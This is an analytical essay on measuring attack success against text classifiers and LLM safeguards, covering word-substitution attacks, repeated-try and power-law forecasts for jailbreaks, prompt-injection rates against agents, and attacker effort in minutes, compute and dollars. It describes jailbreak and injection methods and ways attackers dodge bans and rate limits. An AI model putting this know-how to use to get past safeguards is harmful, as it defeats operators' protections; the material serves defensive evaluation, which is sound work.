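The 99.8 percent was also measured on sentences the classifier had trained on, while the attack used test sentences it had never seen. On test sentences ρ was only 83.1 percent, so an average of about 3,400 of the 20,000 words still flipped the classification. Retraining removed nearly 99 percent of the flips on the training sentences but only 26 percent of those on the test sentences. The classifier seems to have learned to resist changes to the reviews it trained on much better than changes to reviews in general.

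The abstract says that SP-Defense improved ρ by 14.6 percent for BERT, but that figure is the average gain in points on training data. On test data the average gain was 8.7 points, and most of that came from hate speech.

Even the test version of ρ is a poor guide to the attack success rate. On news, BERT without a defense had a ρ of 90.1 percent and an attack success rate of 82.7 percent. With the defense, ρ rose only to 94.1 percent, but the success rate fell to 33.7 percent. On hate speech with a defense, ρ was 92.5 percent and the success rate was 64.4 percent. Someone choosing a filter should use ρ to find words the classifier relies on too heavily, and the success rate to judge resistance to attacks.

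### Whether the edits kept their labels

Xu and colleagues paid people to check 100 news articles and 100 film reviews whose predicted labels SP-Attack, TextFooler and CLARE had all flipped. Two people read each edited text and judged whether it still fit its original label.

| | News: kept label | Film reviews: kept label |
|---|---|---|
| SP-Attack | 87% | 93% |
| CLARE | 82% | 83% |
| TextFooler | 80% | 69% |

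TextFooler did much worse on reviews here than in the studies in the previous section. An answer of "not sure" counted against the edit, and the reviews were short, so one changed word had more influence. The raters also saw no unaltered texts, so ordinary disagreement can't be subtracted. SP-Attack's true shares are therefore probably somewhat higher than 87 and 93 percent.

Multiplying by 87 percent would lower the attack success rate on news from 82.7 to about 72 percent without the defense, and from 33.7 to about 29 percent with it. The 29 percent figure is less certain, because the rated edits seem to come from attacks on undefended classifiers, and edits that fool the retrained classifier may be false successes more often. False successes therefore don't explain the improvement, and the true rate with the defense may be below 29 percent.

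### Whether the attack started over

Replaying old attacks would make the defense look stronger than it is, as it did in the Gemini tests. *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention* (2023) took TextFooler edits that had all fooled an original model and replayed them on a defended one. Only 33.48 percent still worked, which is almost the same as MIT's 33.7 percent but comes from a much easier test.

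SP-Attack tests its candidates on the classifier it is attacking, so Xu and colleagues did more than replay finished texts. The results also suggest this, since the success rate against RoBERTa on film-review sentences rose after retraining, and replaying old successes could hardly have caused that.

The July 2025 revision of the paper doesn't specify whether Xu and colleagues chose the 50 words by recalculating κ for the retrained classifier or kept the list they had made for the original. If they kept it, retraining might have made the classifier less sensitive to "Linux" but left it just as sensitive to some other word that wasn't on the list. A new list would then include that word, and the real rate for a one-word attacker would be above 33.7 percent.

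Some indirect evidence suggests they made a new list. They report ρ for every retrained classifier, and the search that estimates ρ also finds each word's κ, so a new list would have taken almost no extra work. The lab also develops Fibber, a library for testing classifiers. Fibber's *Benchmark* page gives commands for retraining a classifier and then attacking the retrained version, but it doesn't mention SP-Attack.

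Until someone settles the question, 33.7 percent is best read as the attack's success rate with one list of 50 words. Even a new list might leave out many words that work. On test articles, the defended BERT classifier has a ρ of 94.1 percent, which leaves an average of about 1,200 words per article that can flip the classification. Many would fail the similarity check, and they may be concentrated in a minority of articles, but a list of 50 words can include only a small share of them. A useful retest would recalculate κ on the defended classifier and run the attack with the top 50 words, then with the top 500.

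### An attacker who changes a second word

SP-Defense trains a classifier against one-word changes, and it helps even when those changes come from attacks other than its own. Xu and colleagues also ran TextFooler, BAE and CLARE on the eight settings, counting only the successes that changed a single word. The rate of these successes fell in all 24 cases, by an average of 11 points.

Real attackers aren't limited to changing one word. When Xu and colleagues counted edits of any length, the rate fell in 20 of the 24 cases and stayed the same or rose by up to a point in the other four. They present this as evidence that the defense also works against ordinary attacks, but the average drop across the 24 cases was under 5 points, compared with 26 points for SP-Attack. The largest drop was 16.3 points, for BAE against distilBERT on hate speech.

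An attacker will use whichever program works best, so the more useful comparison takes the highest rate of the four attacks before and after the defense:

| Classifier and text | Best attack, no defense | SP-Attack, with SP-Defense | Best attack, with SP-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, news topics | 84.4% | 33.7% | 81.4% |
| BERT, film reviews (MR) | 93.5% | 61.8% | 80.4% |
| BERT, film-review sentences (SST-2) | 87.5% | 68.8% | 84.7% |
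| BERT, hate speech | 92.1% | 64.4% | 75.6% |
| distilBERT, news topics | 89.9% | 43.1% | 83.4% |
| distilBERT, film reviews (MR) | 89.8% | 73.4% | 86.8% |
| distilBERT, film-review sentences (SST-2) | 88.2% | 73.0% | 84.8% |
| distilBERT, hate speech | 94.2% | 68.4% | 78.1% |

CLARE is the best attack against the defended classifier in every row. In the setting behind the announcement, it succeeded 84.4 percent of the time without the defense and 81.4 percent with it. The defended classifier's after-attack accuracy was 17.5 percent under CLARE, compared with 62.5 percent under SP-Attack. Some of CLARE's successes were false, but multiplying by the raters' 82 percent still leaves a success rate of about 67 percent. Averaged over the eight settings, the defense lowered the best attack's success rate from 90 to 82 percent.

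By this measure, the defense did best on hate speech, where the rate fell by about 16 points for both classifiers. This was a real improvement on the task where it matters most, but three in four attacks still worked.

A2T has the same weakness. It held CLARE's success rate to 79.8 percent for BERT on news, slightly better than SP-Defense, but took ten times as long to train. Tamber and colleagues' retrained ranking model also failed against other kinds of edits. They had more success when they combined several kinds of training, including training on crude typing errors, word swaps chosen using the model's internals, and inserted text. The combination could protect a model better than any single method, even against the attack that method was designed to stop. SP-Defense is quick enough to be part of such a combination, but Xu and colleagues tested it only by itself.

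## What a persistent attacker gets from a given rate

A spammer whose message gets caught can send another. To estimate what such a spammer would achieve, an operator has to know how the chance of getting through grows with the number of tries.

### Independent tries

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on the earlier ones. A single try then fails with probability 1 − p. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The any-of-k rate, which is the chance that at least one try succeeds, is what remains:

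**Any-of-k rate = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

Rearranging this gives the number of tries an attacker needs for a target chance T, rounded up to a whole number:

**k = log(1 − T) / log(1 − p)**

In 2025 Anthropic gave success rates of 23.6 and 11.2 percent for attacks on its browser assistant, without and with new safeguards. If those were the chances on each independent try, repetition would have this effect:

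| Tries | p = 23.6% | p = 11.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| 5 | 74.0% | 44.8% |
| 10 | 93.2% | 69.5% |
| 20 | 99.5% | 90.7% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 97.2% |

The safeguards cut the one-attempt success rate by more than half, but after 20 tries the attacker's chance of success is only 9 percentage points lower with them than without. To reach a 95 percent chance, the attacker needs 12 tries without the safeguards and 26 with them.

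At any low success rate p, halving p about doubles the number of tries an attacker needs. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so a 95 percent chance of at least one success takes roughly 3/p tries. An attacker needs 299 tries at 1 percent and 598 at half a percent. The same approximation gives the rule for reading a zero, which puts the 95 percent upper bound on p at about 3/n when n tries all fail.

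An attacker who wants volume cares about the expected number of successes, which is k × p for k tries. For 1,000 spam messages, that is 236 at the higher rate and 112 at the lower one. Halving p halves the amount of spam expected to get through, though it barely changes the chance that at least one message does.

### What counts as another try

The formula takes a one-attempt rate, but the published rate for a text classifier usually isn't one, because the attack program has already tried many candidates on each text.

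SP-Attack's 33.7 percent success rate against the defended news classifier is a good example, because the program tests about 2,150 candidates on an average article before giving up. Putting p = 33.7 percent and k = 10 into the formula gives 98.4 percent, but repeating the same attack ten times on each article would still break only about 33.7 percent of them. This method can't break the other 66.3 percent with this list of words, but a different method might, as CLARE's results showed.

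The formula becomes useful again if the attacker can write another message. A spammer doesn't care which advertisement gets through, and can drop one that the search failed on and move on to the next. Each message, together with the whole search on it, then counts as one try. If a spam filter had the announcement's two rates, 66 and 33.7 percent, a spammer would need 3 messages for a 95 percent chance of getting at least one through at the first rate, and 8 at the second. The number more than doubles because these rates are too high for the 3/p shortcut to apply.

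*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for jailbreaks. With p as the average success rate over all requests, the simple formula holds exactly if the attacker picks a new harmful request at random for every try. It doesn't hold exactly if the attacker keeps trying one request, because some requests are harder than others.

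A spammer who must deliver one particular text, such as a link to a single fraudulent site, is closer to the second case, as is someone trying to get a specific document out of a company's assistant.

### Unequal difficulty

Suppose half of an attacker's messages are easy, with a 39 percent chance of getting through on each try, and the other half are hard, with a 1 percent chance. The average is 20 percent per try. Ten tries get an easy message through 99 percent of the time and a hard one 10 percent of the time, so the average chance of success within ten tries is about 54 percent. The formula, applied to the 20 percent average, gives 89 percent. After 100 tries the true average is 82 percent, while the formula gives nearly 100 percent.

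Early tries tend to succeed on the easy messages, so later tries go mostly to messages that were unlikely to work from the start. If the tries on each message are independent, applying the formula to an average rate gives the true any-of-k rate when every message is equally hard, and overestimates it otherwise.

This is somewhat reassuring for an operator, but only if the attacker keeps trying the hard messages. An attacker who notices which messages get through and writes more like them will succeed more often than the average rate.

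### The Beta model and its power law

To predict an any-of-k rate when difficulty varies, a tester needs to know how p is spread across the inputs. Feng and colleagues describe the spread with a Beta distribution, which can take many shapes over the range from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, set the shape. The average is α / (α + β), and a small α means many inputs have a success chance close to zero.

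The model has a convenient property. If an input has survived j tries, the chance that the next one breaks it is:

**Chance of success after j failures = α / (α + β + j)**

The chance falls with each failure, because a long run of failures is evidence that the input is a hard one. Multiplying the chances of failure for tries 1 to k gives the share of inputs still unbroken. Once k is large, the product is close to a much simpler expression:

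**Share unbroken after k tries ≈ C × k^(−α)**

The constant C equals Γ(α + β) / Γ(β), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. This relationship is a power law, so doubling the number of tries always multiplies the unbroken share by the same factor, 2^(−α).

In one of Feng and colleagues' experiments, the attack randomly scrambled letters and capitals in 159 harmful requests and sent them to the chatbot GPT-4.1-mini. An automatic judge decided which replies were harmful. The fitted values were α = 0.37 and β = 2.14, which give an average one-attempt success rate of 14.7 percent and a C of about 1.25.

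| Tries per request | If all requests were equally hard | Beta model | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.7% | 14.7% | |
| 10 | 79.7% | 49.7% | |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 77.3% | |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 82.4% | 83.3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 90.3% | 92.6% |

The first try has a 14.7 percent chance of success. Under the model, a request that has survived 100 tries has about a 0.4 percent chance of breaking on the next, and each doubling of the number of tries breaks only 23 percent of the remaining requests.

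Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain where the power law comes from. They used earlier data on repeated jailbreaks of several chatbots, covering 159 requests. Each request followed the simple formula, with the chance of continued failure shrinking by a constant factor on every try. The average of that chance over all requests shrank much more slowly and followed a power law for most of the chatbots. They proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law exactly when the distribution of p follows one near zero. There have to be enough very hard requests, in the right proportions, to keep slowing the average's decline. The Beta distribution meets this condition.

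A small Llama 3 model was the exception. Every request succeeded against it within the allowed number of tries, so no group of very hard requests held back the average, and the success rate rose faster than any power law.

The one-attempt rate doesn't determine how fast the any-of-k rate grows, and two attacks can change places. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues also tested an attack called ADV-LLM, which uses a trained model to write text that it adds to the request. Its fitted one-attempt rate was about 27 percent, nearly twice that of the letter-scrambling attack. By 15 tries the scrambling attack had overtaken it, and at 1,000 tries the rates were 92.6 percent for scrambling and 75.2 percent for ADV-LLM. A tester who compared them on a single try would have picked the wrong one to worry about. (At one point Feng and colleagues write that a small α makes the risk grow quickly.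 Their own formula implies the reverse, and ADV-LLM, with an α of 0.16, is the slower of the two.)

#### Forecasting from a small test

The practical use of the model is to predict the rate for many tries from a test with few. The tester estimates α from the number of successes on each input, then starts from the rate measured at n tries:

**Share unbroken at N tries ≈ share unbroken at n tries × (n / N)^α**

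In the worked example, 16.7 percent of requests were unbroken after 200 tries. Multiplying that share by (200 / 1,000)^0.37 gives a predicted 9.2 percent unbroken after 1,000 tries, or a success rate of 90.8 percent. The measured success rate was 92.6 percent.

Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the attack success rate at 1,000 tries. Across 12 combinations of attack, chatbot and judge, their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A more obvious method, which puts each request's measured success rate into the simple formula, was off by 12.04 points because it assumes that a request with no success in 100 tries will never succeed. A request with a true success chance of 0.5 percent per try has a 61 percent chance of failing all 100 tries, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000.

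So testers should record how many tries succeeded on each input, not just whether any did. They don't need many tries per input. In a simulation with a total of 10,000 tries, the estimate of α was most precise with about 10 tries on each of 1,000 inputs.

I would be careful about extending the curve much further than the data. The fitted curve predicts that the scrambling attack needs about 6,000 tries per request to break 95 percent of the requests, but starting from the measured rate at 1,000 tries and using the same α gives about 2,900. Both are reasonable readings of the same experiment, and Feng and colleagues report no measured rate beyond 1,000 tries per request that could show which is closer.

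Their forecasts were too low more often than too high, and the Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in only 9 of the 12 combinations. The model also assumes every input will break eventually. If some never will, the any-of-k rate levels off below 100 percent, and a short test can't easily distinguish an unbreakable input from a very hard one. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect the power law may be less general than it looks, because people who build test collections deliberately include a range of difficulty, and researchers are more likely to write about a striking pattern than a messy one.

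The judge's errors are a further problem. The scrambling attack is of the same kind as Best-of-N, so attempts that the judge wrongly counts as successes can accumulate with every extra try. Here they would look like hard requests on which the attack eventually succeeded.

Both papers studied repeated sampling, mostly on chatbots, and neither tested a text classifier. The same mathematics would apply to a classifier if each try were a new random edit of one message, but the tester would have to measure α for that classifier and that kind of edit. If the classifier always gives the same answer to the same text and the attacker has only a short list of possible edits, the success rate is more likely to level off.

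### Published figures for repeated attacks

Few developers report success rates at more than one number of tries. Anthropic does in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. These figures measure how often prompt injection succeeds against a whole AI agent, not against a text classifier alone. The model itself can ignore an injected instruction, and a classifier that looks for injections is only one of the safeguards around it. The figures are still a good test of the arithmetic.

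In February 2026, Anthropic reported tests of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. The attacks came from Shade, an automated tool made by the security company Gray Swan that revises its attacks between tries. In July, Anthropic reported similar tests of Claude Opus 5, along with a set of 1,130 fixed attacks that had worked on several models in a public competition. The last column below applies the simple formula to the rate per try. All the figures are for models set to reason before acting.

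| Test | Success per try | Tries | At least one success | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, computer use, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, with safeguards | 9.7% | 200 | 57.1% | over 99.9% |
| Opus 5, computer use, no added safeguards | 0.54% | 200 | 7.1% | 66% |
| Opus 5, coding, no added safeguards | 0.56% | 200 | 32.5% | 67% |
| Opus 5, fixed attacks, no added safeguards | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
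| GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

The simple formula overestimates the attacker's success in every row. For Opus 4.6 without safeguards, it predicts certain success within 200 tries, but Shade still failed at about a fifth of its goals. Because Shade learns as it goes, it should have succeeded more often than the formula predicts if every goal were equally hard. Some goals must be far harder than others, or else Shade kept trying variations on ideas that weren't working.

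Opus 5's computer-use test is the clearest case of unequal difficulty. The attacker made 200 tries in each of 14 scenarios, and about 15 of the 2,800 tries succeeded, all in the same scenario. If every try had been equally likely to succeed, about nine scenarios would have been broken. An attacker who wanted what the broken scenario offered would have needed about 13 tries on average, while 200 tries at any of the others got nothing. This difference isn't visible in the averages of 0.54 percent per try and 7.1 percent per scenario, and an operator would want to know which scenario was broken.

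The simple formula is most accurate on the fixed attacks, where it predicts a rate of 3.0 percent at 15 tries and Opus 5's actual rate is 2.0 percent. Rounding can't explain the whole gap, since a one-attempt rate of 0.15 percent would still predict 2.2 percent. But when both p and k are small, the any-of-k rate is close to k × p whatever the spread of difficulty, so the formula is less likely to be far off. These attacks were developed against other models and didn't adapt to Opus 5, so the 2.0 percent doesn't measure what a determined attacker would get in 15 tries.

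The Beta model fits the first row with α at about 0.29, but this doesn't show that the model is right, because a model with two adjustable numbers can match almost any pair of rates. Testing it requires a third rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for an earlier model of 4.7 percent at one try, 33.6 percent at 10 and 63 percent at 100. A Beta distribution matched to the first and last rates predicts 27.5 percent at 10 tries, which is too low. The simple formula predicts 38 percent at 10 tries and 99 percent at 100, both too high.

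Even this test's results are uncertain. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic reports that it and Gray Swan corrected grading errors in what appears to be the same benchmark, and gives Opus 4.5 a rate of only 16.5 percent at 100 tries. The newer figure also leaves out attacks by the user, so it may not cover the same attacks as the older one.

#### What the safeguards bought

The safeguards added for Opus 4.6 were mainly classifiers that detect injections and warn the model. They cut the attack success rate for a single attempt from 17.8 to 9.7 percent, a relative reduction of 46 percent. At 200 attempts the relative reduction was 27 percent, although the simple formula predicts that it would disappear.

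However, the test apparently covered only 14 goals, since the rates at 200 tries are all multiples of one-fourteenth. That would mean the attacker reached 11 goals without the safeguards (Wilson interval 52 to 92 percent) and 8 with the safeguards (33 to 79 percent). Anthropic also describes the test as a simplified scenario with a strong attacker trained against Claude, and expects lower rates in real use.

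An operator who wants to know how good the classifiers are has to test them separately, because the ratio of 9.7 to 17.8, or 54 percent, isn't the share of attacks they miss. A classifier might catch an injection that the model follows anyway, or miss one that the model then ignores.

### What stops an attacker from repeating

This assumes that the attacker can make all k tries. Anthropic calls its tests deliberately permissive for this reason, and notes that a real attacker usually doesn't know the target system and becomes more likely to be detected with every try.

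A limit on the number of tries is the easiest safeguard to analyze. If the operator can limit each attacker to five tries, the first table applies directly, and the defense that cuts p from 23.6 to 11.2 percent cuts the chance of at least one success from 74 to 45 percent. With no limit, both chances approach 100 percent as the number of tries grows.

Bans work in a similar way. Suppose that after each failed try, the operator spots the attacker and shuts them out for good with probability d. A round can end the contest in two ways: the attacker succeeds, with probability p, or fails and gets banned, with probability (1 − p) × d. Otherwise the attacker tries again from the same position. The chance of ever succeeding is therefore the first probability as a share of the two together:

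**Chance of ever succeeding = p / (p + (1 − p) × d)**

| Chance of a ban after each failure | p = 23.6% | p = 11.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 97% | 93% |
| 10% | 76% | 56% |
| 50% | 38% | 20% |
| 100% | 23.6% | 11.2% |

Halving p, the chance that a single try succeeds, gains nothing against an attacker who can keep trying forever without being banned. If the operator bans the attacker after half of all failed tries, halving p almost halves the attacker's overall chance of success. A classifier that lets through one attack in ten may therefore be useful if somebody acts on the nine it catches, but nearly useless against a patient attacker if it only blocks them.

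Besides banning the attacker, an operator who is alerted to ten similar attempts can block that kind of message for everyone, which lowers p for later attempts. The formulas above hold p fixed, so they don't account for this benefit.

Withholding feedback hurts some attackers more than others. A program like TextFooler or Shade needs feedback on each attempt to improve the next. But if a spammer sends 20 different versions of a message, withholding feedback doesn't change the chance that at least one gets through.

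Attackers can get around each of these obstacles. They can replace a banned account if new ones are free, and they can stay under a per-account limit by spreading their attempts over a thousand accounts. An attacker who has practiced on a private copy of the classifier may need only one try.

With prompt injection, the attacker may not need to return. Anthropic points out that a single hidden instruction on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page. If 1,000 agents read it and each has a 0.2 percent chance of obeying, the attacker can expect two successes, though no user will have seen more than one attempt. The operator would notice the pattern only by comparing what the classifier flagged across users.

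## How much effort a defense adds for the attacker

An attacker who can keep trying usually succeeds eventually, so many attack success rates approach 100 percent whatever the defense. The effort needed to succeed can still vary enormously between defenses. A filter that takes a day's work to beat is much better than one that takes a minute, even if a determined person can beat both.

The basic measure is an average:

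**Cost per success = everything spent on attacks, including failed ones / number of successes**

Effort can be measured in hours, queries, computing or money. If every attempt takes the same effort, the formula reduces to the effort per attempt divided by the success rate. A spammer who spends $1 on each message would pay $1.52 per success at a rate of 66 percent and $2.97 at 33.7 percent, so halving the rate roughly doubles the cost.

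A defense can also make each attempt slower, which the success rate doesn't show. When Tamber and colleagues ran their large search against a retrained ranking model, the success rate fell from 99.7 to 78 percent, but the average search grew from 63 steps to 263. Dividing the steps by the success rate gives about 63 steps per success before retraining and 337 after, more than a fivefold increase.

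### Redwood's injury classifier

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt by the AI safety organization Redwood Research to build a classifier that would never miss an injury to a character in a story. A language model reads three sentences of a story and proposes a fourth, and the classifier blocks the proposal if it introduces an injury. The injuries stood in for catastrophes, where even one failure is too many.

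The classifier estimated the probability that each proposed sentence was injurious, and the researchers blocked anything above about 0.2 percent. That threshold also blocked about a quarter of harmless text, which would make an email filter unusable. In this system, a false positive only meant that the language model had to try again, which it did until a sentence passed. People preferred filtered sentences to unfiltered ones about 49 percent of the time, counting a tie as half, so the strict threshold barely reduced the quality of the writing.

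Of 100,033 snippets collected without any attack, 2,447 contained an injury. The classifier missed two of these before adversarial training and two after. The Wilson interval for two misses in 2,447 is about 0.02 to 0.3 percent, so even a test this large could not show whether the training had halved the failure rate.

Ziegler and colleagues paid contractors to attack the classifier and timed them. Some worked by hand, while others used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score. When they clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements in order of how much each would lower the score. The tool automates much of what TextFooler does, but a person still has to make sure the story includes the injury.

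The adversarial training used about 19,000 labeled snippets from three sources: contractors writing by hand, a language model paraphrasing their work, and contractors using the tool. These are the average minutes per successful attack, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets:

| | Original classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |
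| With the tool | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |

The training doubled the time that contractors with the tool needed to beat the classifier, and slightly more than doubled it for contractors without the tool. The intervals don't overlap, so the increases are unlikely to be due to chance. But the tool offset most of the added time. Contractors with the tool beat the trained classifier in 26 minutes, while contractors without it had needed 20 minutes to beat the original.

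The attacker's successes also became somewhat milder. One researcher rated ten texts that had fooled each classifier, without knowing which classifier each text had fooled. In the worst text that got past the original, a character had lost a hand, while the worst that got past the trained version only implied that someone's father had died earlier. Ten texts per classifier and one rater are weak evidence, but if the pattern is real, the effort needed for a serious success rose by more than the effort for an average one.

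### Redwood's second look

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the training had made similar attacks harder but had not eliminated failures. In September 2022, Daniel Ziegler, writing as dmz, was more critical in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. He wrote that the tone of the team's first announcement had been "too positive" and that the classifier was not robust.

After the paper came out, a colleague spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10 percent chance of being injurious, low enough to pass. One example from someone who knew the system well doesn't establish an average, but it suggests that a skilled attacker needed little more time to find a blatant failure than a contractor needed to find a borderline one.

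dmz also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to spot telltale signs of the contractors' attacks. Many contractors had found a simple trick and kept using it, and the team had updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted rewrites. An attacker with different habits might have found the trained version hardly any more difficult.

A follow-up check supports the suspicion that the classifier hadn't learned much about injuries in general. With an ordinary threshold of 50 percent, it labeled over 99 percent of the tool-assisted rewrites in a validation set as harmless, although most of them described injuries. Its ability to catch injuries depended heavily on the very strict threshold.

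The rise from 13 to 26 minutes reliably measures how one group of contractors performed with one tool, but other attackers might need more or less time.

### More training against a longer search

Working time is expensive to measure, and researchers can't easily increase it a thousandfold. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured effort in compute instead, which let them vary it for both attacker and defender.

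They turned language models of many sizes into classifiers. One family of models, Pythia, ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, which are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. The other, Qwen2.5, went up to 14 billion. The six tasks, of which the Qwen2.5 models did only the first four, were:

- deciding whether an email is spam
- deciding whether a film review is positive
- choosing the more helpful of two chatbot conversations
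- choosing the more harmless of two chatbot conversations
- checking whether two passwords match
- deciding which of two words is longer.

The main attack, GCG, adds ten tokens (words or pieces of words) of gibberish to the end of a text. One harmless email in the test ended with a string that included "debtors rheumatoid stick wretched". The program searches for these tokens in rounds. In each round, it uses the model's internals to pick promising replacements for single tokens, tries them and keeps the best. The attack counted as a success if the classifier made an error in either direction.

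Without a defense, bigger models weren't reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse against the attack than one with 124 million.

Adversarial training helped in every case. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 more texts using the current version of the model, added the results to a pool, and retrained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from unaltered examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent. Further rounds cut it to below 5 percent for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved.

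Those rates hold only for a search of a certain length. Howe and colleagues found that success rises smoothly with the computing spent, before and after the training. They model the odds of success, which are the success rate divided by the failure rate:

**p / (1 − p) = B × C^a**

Here p is the attack success rate, C is the computing used on each text, and B and a are constants fitted to the measurements. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that a is 1, so that ten times the computing gives ten times the odds of success. An attack that succeeds on 2 percent of texts would then succeed on 17 percent with ten times the computing, 67 percent with 100 times and 95 percent with 1,000 times.

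### What happens when both sides double their spending

Since the success rate depends on the attacker's budget, Howe and colleagues also held the rate at 2 percent and calculated how much computing the attacker needed to reach it. More adversarial training raises that amount. They plotted the two quantities against each other on logarithmic scales, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, and looked at the slope of the trend:

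**Growth in the attacker's computing = (growth in training computing)^slope**

If the slope is 1, a defender who doubles training compute forces the attacker to double their compute as well to keep succeeding 2 percent of the time. On the spam task, the slope was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker needs less than double the compute to maintain that rate, and an attacker who does double it will succeed more than 2 percent of the time.

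This example uses an invented slope of 0.5. The last column applies the odds formula, again with a = 1, to an attacker whose budget grows as fast as the defender's.

| Training computing | Attacker's computing for a 2% ASR | ASR if the attacker matches the defender's growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 2% |
| 2× | 1.4× | 2.8% |
| 4× | 2× | 3.9% |
| 16× | 4× | 7.5% |
| 256× | 16× | 25% |

To make the attack 16 times as expensive, the defender has to spend 256 times as much on training.

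The slope, though, compares how fast the attacker's and defender's computing must grow, not how much each uses. A defender trains a model once and uses it on every text. Howe and colleagues calculated the attacker's computing for a single text, and at a 2 percent success rate an attacker gets through on only one text in 50. A large mail service might therefore use less computing than all its attackers combined for a long time, even with a slope well below 1. The attacker in these tests could also see the model's internals, which an outsider usually can't.

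More encouragingly, larger models took more compute to attack for the same amount of training compute. If that trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could take more compute than defending it. This projection goes beyond the sizes that Howe and colleagues tested, and at every size they did test, doubling both sides' compute helped the attacker.

Attacking a larger model takes more computing partly because the model needs more computing to answer each query. That matters to an attacker who runs a private copy, but when an attacker probes a free online service, the operator pays for the computing. Larger models also took more computing in total to defend, although they needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness.

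#### Moving the gibberish

The training had used gibberish at the end of the text. It also protected the models against BEAST, a weaker attack that adds text in the same place. When Howe and colleagues inserted the gibberish 90 percent of the way through instead, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. When they put it at the start, no model reliably resisted it, whatever its size. (They ran this last test only once per model because it was expensive.)

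An attacker could therefore avoid much of the added effort by moving ten tokens. The defense from MIT had a similar gap when the attacker used CLARE. Effort per success is a useful guide only if the tester measures it for the easiest attack available, even if the training didn't cover that attack.

### Expert hours against deployed systems

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the best-known figures on attacker effort for systems already in public use. Experts at the institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, time how long they take to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a chatbot's protections for many harmful requests. Those protections often include both the chatbot's own training and classifiers that check the conversation.

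The institute's experts took 10 minutes to jailbreak one system for requests about biological misuse. They took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, to jailbreak another system released six months later. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer. Its experts have still found a universal jailbreak for every system they've tested.

Those seven hours apply to one of the most heavily defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies, a member of the institute's team, describes a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took from about half an hour to five hours to break. An operator who buys a system because experts needed hours to defeat its protections should check that those hours were for the kind of misuse the operator is worried about.

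More capable models weren't much harder to break. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness. The UK AI Security Institute attributes most of the improvement in robustness to companies' work on their defenses.

Davies calls the time to attack "a pretty rough metric". The 40-fold figure compares two systems, and the time each takes to break depends on who is attacking and what they already know. The first system was broken quickly because a public attack worked on it. Davies also expects attackers to keep getting more sophisticated, so the same defense may take fewer hours to beat next year.

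The hours also measure something different from Redwood's minutes. A contractor took 26 minutes to get one text past the classifier, while an expert took seven hours to find a method that works repeatedly. If the method is used for 100 harmful requests, the seven hours average about four minutes per request. If the operator notices and blocks it after two requests, the average is three and a half hours. The speed of the operator's response can therefore matter as much as the time the experts needed.

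### The price of an automated attack

FAR.AI, the nonprofit where most of Howe's team worked, has measured the attacker's cost in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes July 2026 tests in which a program automatically combined known jailbreak techniques to attack four chatbots. The researchers calculated how much an attacker using this program would spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

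| Model | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 ($24 for cyberattacks alone) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | none found; over $14,000 if one exists |

The difference between the cheapest and the most expensive is more than a hundredfold, which is far more useful to a buyer than knowing that all chatbots can be broken. The $14,000 is an estimate of how much an attacker could spend on this program without success, and a better program might succeed for less. FAR.AI also assumed a low-effort attacker. On some models, an expert who could learn from earlier results found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

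### When added effort deters

An attacker who wants money will stop when a success costs more than it brings in. So a defense that raises this cost deters only the attackers who make more per success than the old cost but less than the new one.

If contractors' time costs $30 an hour, Redwood's 13 and 26 minutes come to $6.50 and $13 per success. The training would deter someone who expects to make $10 from each success. It would make no difference to someone who expects $5, who already had no reason to attack, or to someone who expects $1,000.

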